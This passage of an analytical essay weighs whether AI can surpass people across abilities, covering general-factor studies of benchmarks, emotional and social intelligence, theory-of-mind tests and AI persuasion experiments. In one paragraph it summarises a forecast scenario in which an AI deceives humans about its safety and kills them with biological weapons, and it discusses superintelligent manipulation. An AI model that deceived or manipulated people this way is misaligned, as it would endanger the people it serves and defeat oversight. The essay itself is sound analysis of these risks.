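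Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He said Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and proposed a world government as the remedy for world conflict, an idea that would be no better if he had thought of it in seconds. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times as fast barely helps, and that experiments would still take time. Aaronson called this a switcheroo, because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding the few theories worth trying, in addition to its greater speed.

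Aaronson's argument about search is stronger than Pinker's, but Pinker is right about breadth, since a faster Einstein would still fall short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Aaronson's larger example avoids this problem by adding simulations of John von Neumann, the mathematician Ramanujan and Jane Austen, all able to work together. A collection of specialists might lead in nearly every domain without any member having general intelligence in the sense Pinker rejects. The collection would need a way to choose which member to ask, but someone who thinks intelligence consists of many abilities has no particular reason to think that impossible.

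The following month, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* included Pinker's explanation of why he rejects extrapolating g, even though he defends it as a real statistical pattern in human test scores. Pinker compared g to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but he argued that this doesn't explain how bodies work, and that projecting the score upwards to a "superathlete" is fantasy. He added that computers of the 1970s could already beat people at several parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but this didn't help them drive. He likened "superintelligence" to Superman's "superpower", a set of separate feats combined only in imagination.

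Pinker's pentathlon analogy still allows one mind to outrank another overall, because an athlete who wins all five events wins under any points system. Aaronson came close to making this point when he asked in reply what happens when machines can do "everything important that we can do, much better than we can". Nothing in physics seems to forbid such machines, and they don't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Pinker answered that even driving had proved far harder to automate than he expected, and he doubted that anyone had an engineering or economic reason to duplicate a whole human being.

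### The cruise ship and the snake

The argument resumed in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and defended his view. In the passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and then clever people to an all-knowing machine. He says an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

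Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass people. He also cites studies that find a general factor in animals and AI systems, but says his argument needs only the "drop-dead obvious fact" that GPT-6 beats GPT-2 in every way. If that is true, GPT-6 can be ranked above GPT-2 without any scale of intelligence.

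Alexander answers Pinker's objection with a parody. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, published by Garfinkel and colleagues in 2017, is a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a person, on the grounds that size has no single measure. A snake can be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that words like "bigger" are vague in close cases but useful in extreme ones.

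The joke rebuts the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless. It doesn't show that AI systems will surpass humans in every ability, as the cruise ship surpasses a person in length, width, height and weight. At present they look more like the snake, and arguments about the meaning of words can't settle whether they will stay that way.

Alexander calls the unevenness of AI abilities "spikiness" and regards it as a feature of the current stage. If AI keeps improving, it should eventually pass people even at the things it is relatively bad at. He accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but sees no compelling reason why that should happen just below the human level. This is reasonable for a single ability, but many abilities might each level off at a different point. If each of twenty abilities has a 95% chance of passing the human level before it stops improving, and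 they all rise together, the chance that every one passes is still 95%. If they are independent, it falls to 36%, though the chance that at least eighteen pass is 92%. Whether AI passes people at "virtually all" abilities therefore depends a lot on how closely the abilities are tied together and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

Alexander also says that Pinker began doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker pointed to a model that couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and later models solved much harder problems.

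Pinker's 2022 essay was a little more careful than this summary suggests. Asked whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the last, he wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that success wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He also admitted that neural networks had refuted his intuitions. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary, he has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become. His doubt was still wrong, and it was one of the few testable parts of his position. His 2023 remark is harder to judge, because "exponentially" requires a unit of intelligence and Pinker denies that there is one.

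Pinker (2026) returns to intelligence in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which also discusses consciousness, altruism and rationality. He opens with the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI convinces people that it is safe, brings them great prosperity and kills them with biological weapons in 2030. This AI has a very broad range of abilities, since it has to be good at deception and running an economy as well as biology.

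### Whether the unevenness lasts

Oldenburg and colleagues observe that realists tend to see a system's failures as engineering problems that more data or larger models will fix. Pluralists see a mismatch between the system and the task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains, and they think savant systems are much more likely than a machine that beats us at virtually everything. Pinker doubts there is much incentive to build such a machine, since in his example nobody needs a self-driving car that can babysit. His argument looks weaker if Alexander is right that language models often improve at skills nobody specifically trained them in.

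Both sides expect AI's abilities to be uneven today, so measuring them once can't show which side is right. Researchers would have to fix a list of abilities in advance and test them over several generations of models, so that sceptics can't keep adding new failures and enthusiasts can't drop tasks that AI does badly. They should also track AI's worst results relative to people, because the average can rise for years while one ability doesn't improve. Alexander is right if the worst results keep rising until they pass the human level, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right if some level off below it while the others keep improving.

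The weakest form of the claim that people will always keep some advantage is almost impossible to refute. There are so many possible tasks that people will probably be better than machines at some of them, even if only minor ones such as guessing what a sibling will order for lunch. The claim matters if the remaining human strengths are ones people care about, or ones that a machine's other abilities depend on.

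It would also help to know how weak abilities improve. If one improves when developers train a model on other things, it probably shares a cause with the abilities they were training, but if it improves only after work aimed directly at it, Pinker's picture of separate gadgets fits better. He thought in 2022 that self-driving cars had advanced this way, through enormous ingenuity directed at driving.

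## Do abilities rise together in people, animals and AI systems?

Psychologists have been asking whether abilities rise and fall together since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others. He thought a single underlying ability was responsible for this pattern, which is summarised by a general factor called g. Researchers have since looked for a general factor in animals and, over the past few years, in language models. If this factor is strong enough, the systems compared will rank in nearly the same order however their abilities are weighted.

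### From a table of scores to one factor

The method needs a table with a row for each person or model and a column for each test. Here is a small invented example:

| | Mathematics | Tact |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 30 |

1. Put the tests on a common footing. In each column, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Both columns become −1, 0 and 1.
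2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that a high score on one test doesn't go with either high or low scores on the other. Here it is 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between the rows. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Here the two tests get equal weights.
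4. Divide the variation that the component captures by the total. Here it captures everything, so it "explains 100% of the variance".

If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the first principal component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.45 give just under 50%. Five unrelated tests still give 20%, so a short list of tests makes any factor look a little stronger than it is. Strict factor analysis first removes the variance specific to each test, including random error, so shares from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

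Suppose a person scores 50 on both tests. Model 3 easily beats the person at mathematics but loses at tact, even though one component explains every difference between the models. Step 1 removed the information that would have shown this. So a general factor among AI models is evidence that their abilities rise together, but it can't show that they will pass the human level together.

The factor also doesn't have to be a single ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) mentions an alternative explanation that goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. If a mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test used 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. A general factor would appear even though none of the processes was general. Scores might also correlate because abilities help one another grow, as when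 a child who reads well finds more to reason about.

The result also depends on who or what is tested. Height and vocabulary rise together among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but most of that connection disappears among adults of the same age. So a factor found in one population may be weaker or absent in another, and language models are a very unusual population.

### Feelings and puzzles

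In people, tests of different abilities correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Many psychologists use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which arranges human abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) are in the middle, and narrow skills are at the bottom.

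MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, asked whether emotional intelligence belongs in the middle layer. They used 688 students' scores on fifteen measures of five established abilities and six measures of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. After comparing several models of how the scores might fit together, they proposed giving emotional intelligence a similar standing to fluid intelligence. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, found support for a layered structure in data from 830 people who took a different set of tests.

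Emotional intelligence correlates fairly strongly with other broad abilities. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of around 0.60, after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. If both abilities follow a bell curve, people whose verbal ability is two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in emotional intelligence, and about one in fifteen of them will be below the mean.

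It is less clear how much of emotional intelligence is a separate ability. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* analysed a test of several emotional skills and concluded that only emotion regulation had enough reliable variance beyond the general factor to justify its own score. But Mayer and colleagues report that emotional intelligence helps predict job performance and relationship quality even after accounting for other abilities, so it is unlikely to be just g.

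All these figures come from ability tests, which ask people to solve problems. For example, a person might watch a short video of a face and name the emotion, or read about an argument and pick the response most likely to calm it. *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* explains that other researchers use "emotional intelligence" to mean personality traits and people's own view of their emotional lives. They measure it with questionnaires. Someone who constantly misreads others may not know it and may rate themselves highly, so a correlation with self-reported emotional intelligence is weak evidence about skill.

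Ability tests need correct answers, but questions about emotions have no ready-made ones. Test designers have often scored by consensus, giving an answer more marks if more people chose it. *Overemphasized “g”* lists this as a problem to settle before emotional intelligence joins the standard model. Consensus scoring is also a serious problem for measuring anything superhuman, because a test-taker who notices what everybody else missed will lose marks for it. For the new version of their test, Mayer and colleagues had eight psychologists consult the research, discuss the answers and drop questions that had no clear answer. This should help, but the answer key is still limited to what the eight could agree on.

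The tests also cover only part of social ability. Winning over a hostile meeting takes some of the same understanding as choosing a good reply in a written scene, but it also takes timing, nerve and the ability to respond to what people do next. We can't assume the correlation of 0.60 holds for these skills without measuring them separately.

### Dogs, deer and primates

Ilić and Gignac cite evidence of a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer adds mice. To look for this factor in dogs, researchers give many dogs the same tasks and check whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the others, much as Spearman did with people. The result could depend on something as simple as which dogs are healthy.

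Alexander also compares abilities between species. He cites work on primates by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, and later studies of other animals, as confirming that chimpanzees are smarter than mice or ants. He suggests that the general factor between species may depend on little more than how many neurons an animal has. Finding a general factor within each species doesn't show that there is one between species, since individual dogs could differ mainly in health while species differ mainly in brain size. The comparison between species is more relevant to reasoning about machines, because AI systems also differ in design and size.

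Even if a strong general factor explained differences between species, some species could still have exceptional specialized abilities. Oldenburg and colleagues mention Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides seeds in thousands of places and has an extraordinary memory for where they are. Other birds survive by different strategies, and a general score for birds would not predict the nutcracker's memory. If a factor explains half the variance, specialized abilities like this one may account for much of the other half.

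### Checking the 80%

For AI, Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). He says they found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark" (a standard set of test questions), from grammar to software engineering. They do report "nearly 80%", but the rest of his summary is too broad.

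Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 base models, which are language models before the extra training that turns them into assistants. They used one benchmark of general knowledge, three of common sense, and one each of school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The 80% is an average across these eight benchmarks, and the figure for any one of them can be far from it. If a component explained 91% of the variance on seven tests and none on the eighth, the overall figure would still be 80%. The 80% also describes differences between models, which Alexander's phrase "an AI's scores" obscures. Adding two more components, one emphasising mathematics and coding and the other mainly programming, raises the share of variance explained to about 97%.

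Another of their results supports Alexander's view better. They used simple benchmark scores, and only models weaker than GPT-3.5, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. We would expect this if benchmarks measure something that matters outside them. However, they identified programming ability as the main driver of agent performance, so the prediction didn't rest on general ability alone.

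The models Ilić and Gignac tested had a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests, well above the human figure. The researchers had expected four separate groups of abilities beneath the general factor, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. The correlations were high partly because a machine can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces the effect of luck on its scores. On the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. The researchers also suspected that their tests were too similar, with none measuring spatial ability, so they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence".

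Both studies used models that are now old. Later analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3; Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*; and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Every one of them found a general factor, and Haznitrama and colleagues found theirs across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The other studies differ a good deal in how much that factor explains:

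| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The last column doesn't rank the models by how general they are. Krakauer's 90% comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Epoch AI's set of tests is much more varied, including video understanding and operating a computer, but many of the scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of similar models.

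### Newer, bigger and better at everything

Release dates can make AI models' scores on different tests rise together, as age does with children's scores. Models were bad at nearly everything in 2019 and good at a great deal by 2025, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the table includes models from both years. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, which have a median of 0.73. Krakauer removed the effect by measuring how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date. The general component's share on the five tests fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained. Models that do better than expected for their release date at mathematics also tend to do so at programming.

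Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm anything. Models from a short period also differ less from one another, so chance affects their order more. When he kept all the earlier models and added new ones in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

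He finds further evidence of specialisation in the correlations between the five tests after the general component is removed. Seven of the ten become negative, and the average is −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce something similar, so the negative correlations need not reflect trade-offs between abilities. The component gives the five tests almost equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on another, and with five tests this makes the average correlation about −1/4. The two pairs that stay clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

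Kearns thinks the dominant factor in many of these studies mostly reflects model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). In Kearns's data, removing the effect of size lowers the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. This is a good reason not to call the factor an ability, but it is a weaker objection to Alexander, who thinks model size and training data raise all the abilities together, much as he thinks neurons do in animals. However, Kearns's dominant factor shares only about 47% of its variance with size, so size can't fully explain it.

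A less conspicuous result in the thesis may be more important. Kearns repeated the analysis with a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, where a percentage score can hardly move. The largest factor's portion of the shared variance fell from 72% to 41%, with another factor close behind. This happened whether or not the analysis included size, so the change of scale was enough to cause it. Going from 90% to 95% on a test halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which is the bigger improvement, and how dominant the general factor looks depends partly on what they decide.

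The same difficulty affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known single score for AI models. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty from models that took several of them. Models score higher if they do better on harder benchmarks. This lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even when the older tests have become too easy to be useful. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that, as with IQ, the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, so the index is better evidence of which of two models is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

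### One ability or a lot of separate work

Epoch AI's post describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once and even those with nothing in common rise together.

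The evidence for the contingent world is a second component in the benchmark scores. Models that score high on it tend to be good at operating software and completing office tasks, and relatively bad at understanding video and doing very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Claudes. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, and the author doesn't put much weight on it. He gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though they would also spend this way if training on one task helped with many others.

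If models improve at skills nobody trained them in, as Alexander claims, that would be evidence for the deep world. The claim is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. A model that writes better sonnets may have become more intelligent, or it may have been trained on more sonnets. In the deep world, a model that keeps getting better at mathematics should also get better at comforting people. In the contingent world, this will happen only if somebody pays for it, and developers may not improve an ability they don't expect to profit from.

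### What isn't on the tests

None of the AI studies in the table includes a test like the ones MacCann and colleagues gave to students. The AI benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They can show that these abilities are closely connected in language models, but not whether untested abilities are connected to them. Even scores on the tests that developers do use are not always closely correlated. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge.

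The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a study of this kind needs to cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, which took psychologists decades to do for people, and that AI may need different tests. It cites conflicting results as a sign of the problem. One study from 2023 found three factors in language models, while another found one.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten components, drawn from the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The components include general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and each counts for 10% of the score. The equal weights reward breadth, but a system that failed completely at one component could still score 90%. General knowledge includes social science, which is not the same as social skill.

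A definition built on this model may not include emotional ability. It isn't among the seven broad abilities that Ilić and Gignac identify as the most commonly investigated, and MacCann and colleagues were proposing to add it. Practical ability may be left out too. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Krakauer cites, complained decades ago that g emphasizes analytical reasoning too much and creative and practical reasoning too little.

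Google DeepMind has also turned to cognitive science. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the company announces a taxonomy of cognitive abilities and says that tracking progress will take a wide range of methods. Unlike a percentage score, a taxonomy can include the ability to deal with people without anyone having to decide how much it should count. Leaving an ability out of a score doesn't avoid that decision, because it gives the ability a weight of zero.

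Haznitrama and colleagues found the usual general factor, then gave ten models a different kind of test, using three that psychologists use on patients and volunteers. In one, the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. The best models matched or beat people when they got the tests as text, but did worse with pictures. On the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 from pictures alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a written version of the same information. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on the easy picture version, but averaged 0.79 on the hard one, and its scores varied a lot between runs.

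People had different difficulties. Eleven volunteers scored about 0.9 on the box test when they had to remember their own moves, and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record but still lost track of what followed from it. In a test of abstract patterns, people got about 81% right with pictures but only about 44% with strings of symbols, the format that suited the machines. The exact figures are uncertain with so few volunteers, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro belong to an earlier generation of models, so the gap may have narrowed. But the strongest models of their time, which did well on a wide range of benchmarks, still had a weakness that their general scores would not have predicted.

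Epoch AI's author suggests looking for more cases like this by choosing a benchmark that measures something unusual that models can't have seen in training, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. He warns that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, so a fair test would also have to include those with unremarkable results. Skill with people is a good candidate for such a benchmark because it would greatly affect what a superintelligence could do, and most of the usual benchmarks don't measure it.

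## Social ability in one mind and in groups

Social ability includes at least three skills: understanding and predicting others, influencing them, and cooperating with them. Someone can be good at one without being good at the rest. A successful con artist reads his victims accurately and influences them, but he would make a bad business partner. A charity's leaflet can move thousands of people to donate, though it has no ability to understand them. A nurse who leaves clear notes for the next shift cooperates well with colleagues she may barely know.

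Some animals can also read others' intentions without being inclined to cooperate. In experiments with apes and children, a researcher pretends to struggle with a simple task to see who will work out what he wants and help him. Small children help eagerly. Great apes can sometimes understand what a person intends, but according to *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of a book by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, they help only when they get food for it. Tomasello thinks "shared intentionality" sets people apart. In a passage quoted in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, he describes it as collaboration in which the participants share psychological states, such as a common goal and plan. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs need this. A machine could predict its partner's every step and still drop the sofa because it was following its own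 plan.

### The starving professor

People often don't worry about superintelligence because they expect it to be clever but socially helpless. Yudkowsky (2006) answers this in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observes that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, and conclude that success takes something besides intelligence, such as enthusiasm, education or social skills. He replies that all of these are cognitive too. "Social skills reside in the brain, not the liver," he writes, and he points out that chimpanzees don't run companies.

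He thinks the professor and the executive differ only slightly, and that both have the general intelligence that separates people from other species. He calls the differences that g measures "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". Someone who pictures a superintelligence as "book-smarts-in-a-box" mistakes the small difference between the two men for the whole of intelligence. That person therefore expects a machine that is superb at chess and abstract mathematics but no better than anyone else at persuasion, manipulation or long-term strategy.

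Yudkowsky also anticipates the suggestion that his line from the village idiot to Einstein should end with a diplomat instead, such as the German statesman Otto von Bismarck. He calls this the mirror image of the same error, because both men are barely ahead of the village idiot on his line.

This is a good argument against treating charm as something mysterious that no machine could have. If brains produce charm by processing information, a machine might do the same. But a machine with superhuman mathematical ability wouldn't necessarily have superhuman charm, because two abilities can depend on the same organ and still be different. Scientific American's *Why We Are Wired to Connect* reports brain-imaging research that found separate networks for social and non-social thinking. When one becomes more active, the other tends to become less active. The same people could still tend to have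 both networks working well, and the correlation of about 0.60 between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities suggests that they often do.

The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness. Chimpanzees are worse than people at both running companies and proving theorems, which we'd expect if one ability were responsible for both. But we'd also expect it if two abilities had both improved since the species separated, or if people had become much better at learning from one another. Yudkowsky's argument is most useful as a reminder that the word "superintelligence" already includes social skill, but whether the machines companies build will have that skill is a separate question.

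### Shared life, bodies, trust and standing

Critics can accept that social skill is in the brain and still doubt that a machine could acquire it. People learn to deal with others by growing up among them, with bodies that get hungry, blush and need looking after. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's hypothesis about how this starts. A curious young chimpanzee can explore alone, but a human baby has a quick mind and can't yet get anywhere, so it watches its caregivers and learns about the world from their reactions. If this is right, human social attention grows out of months of helplessness, which no AI system goes through.

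Children learn social skills from their carers, but a machine might acquire them in another way. Language models learn from an enormous record of people arguing, flirting, apologising and consoling one another, which must contain some of what a child learns from its carers. But people write about quarrels more often than comfortable silences, and they seldom write down what everyone in the room already knows. A model could therefore be excellent at writing a letter of condolence but poor at noticing that a visitor wants to leave.

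Trust and standing are harder to reply to because they exist outside the speaker's brain. When a family doctor tells a patient to stop drinking, the advice works partly because she has a licence and has been right before. A stranger could say the same words in the same tone and have no effect. However socially skilled a machine is, it can still lack the doctor's standing and the patient's trust, which exist in the patient's memory and in the rules of a profession.

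Thinking faster doesn't help a machine build trust much sooner, because a year's worth of promises still takes a year to keep. But a machine could deal with a million people at once and build up a record with all of them, although one public betrayal might lose it everyone's trust. It could also gain trust by speaking for a company or government that people already trust, or by getting a respected person to speak for it. The need for trust therefore limits how quickly social skill turns into power, but it isn't a reason to think the skill itself is beyond machines.

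### Apes and two-year-olds

Social skill may be a source of general intelligence rather than a by-product of it. Perhaps people are good at mathematics and engineering because they are unusually good at learning from one another.

In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a person demonstrate it. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right. On the social trials, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time.

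If people were apes with more of one general ability, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a later study, reports that Herrmann and colleagues found no support for the general intelligence hypothesis in their results. They favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people have special skills for learning from and with others, which appear early and help them develop the rest of their intellect.

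The children's age could explain why they only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tests, but not why they did so much better on the social ones. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average and the children were much younger, so a defender of the single scale could argue that the children's general ability hadn't developed yet.

There are better reasons for caution. The experimenters were human, which presumably made it easier for children to follow a gaze or copy a demonstration. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and were surprised to find the monkeys' results largely comparable to those of the apes. Perhaps monkeys and apes are more alike than people think. But if the tests are too coarse to distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, then a tie between chimpanzees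 and children on the physical part doesn't mean much. The social gap is also smaller than a single score suggests. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object to be, as though expecting that person to go there, and they direct information to group members who lack it.

Orangutans also give some support to the cultural hypothesis. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are sociable and Bornean ones more solitary. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared the two in zoos, where both live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better learning in general, including learning alone. However, the Sumatrans were also more cautious,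 gentler and better at restraining themselves, so temperament could explain some of the difference.

Human social ability may have grown out of rivalry. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares two hypotheses for why the human brain roughly tripled in size within a few million years. One is that people needed bigger brains to outwit rivals whose brains were also growing. The other is that a growing stock of shared know-how rewarded those who could absorb more of it. The Machiavellian hypothesis mainly explains the ability to read and influence other people, while the cultural one fits cooperation better, at least between those who teach and those who learn.

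If the cultural account is even partly right, the picture of an enlarged Einstein leaves out the teachers and books from which he learned his mathematics. Without them he would not have got to relativity, however large his brain was. The account also strengthens the reading-group participant's suspicion that humanity's rise came from an ability to store and pass on information. A machine could still become a great physicist without growing up among people, because it can read the books. Language models start with a large share of what centuries of social learning produced, without having had a teacher. But they may not get from reading the skill of learning from a colleague who is explaining something badly.

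### Whether language models can read minds

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The standard test involves a false belief. For example, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but can't see inside. What does Sam think is in the bag? Very young children tend to answer "popcorn", because they know that is what it contains. To answer "chocolate", a child has to distinguish what Sam believes from what is true.

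Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models 40 tasks of this kind. He added versions of each story in which the person's belief was true, so that models couldn't succeed by a simple trick, and counted a task as solved only if the model got every version right. In results published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children did in earlier studies.

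Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already shown in 2023 that such a success could be fragile. He changed small details in the standard stories and tested a slightly older model that did well on the originals. In one version, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when the story said that Sam couldn't read the label. A person who understood why the original answer was right would be unlikely to miss these changes, so the model was probably relying on how such stories usually go.

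These models are now old, and their failures are poor evidence of what the strongest systems of 2026 would do with a transparent bag. The method is still useful because a model can pass a familiar test either by tracking beliefs or by having seen many similar questions. A small change that reverses the right answer can distinguish the two, until that change becomes familiar too. People also make mistakes when a familiar puzzle is changed, so researchers should give them the altered versions as well.

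Even a perfect score would show only part of the ability to read other people, because the stories give the reader all the relevant facts: what is in the bag, what is written on the label and what Sam can see. In a meeting, someone has to notice without being told that the finance director hasn't read the report, perhaps from a vague question she asks, and then decide whether it matters.

### Debaters, canvassers and fast typists

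The evidence about influence is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and they compared every result with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

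Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, but others had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each.

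| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate calculation, in which the AI's lead over the same debaters before coaching was 6.0. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual who did better than the AI.

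The coaching let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions and look at their own old conversations alongside what the AI would have said. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to about the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. It isn't clear from their data why volume works. Each claim might add a little,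 or a larger number might be more likely to include the one that a particular listener cares about.

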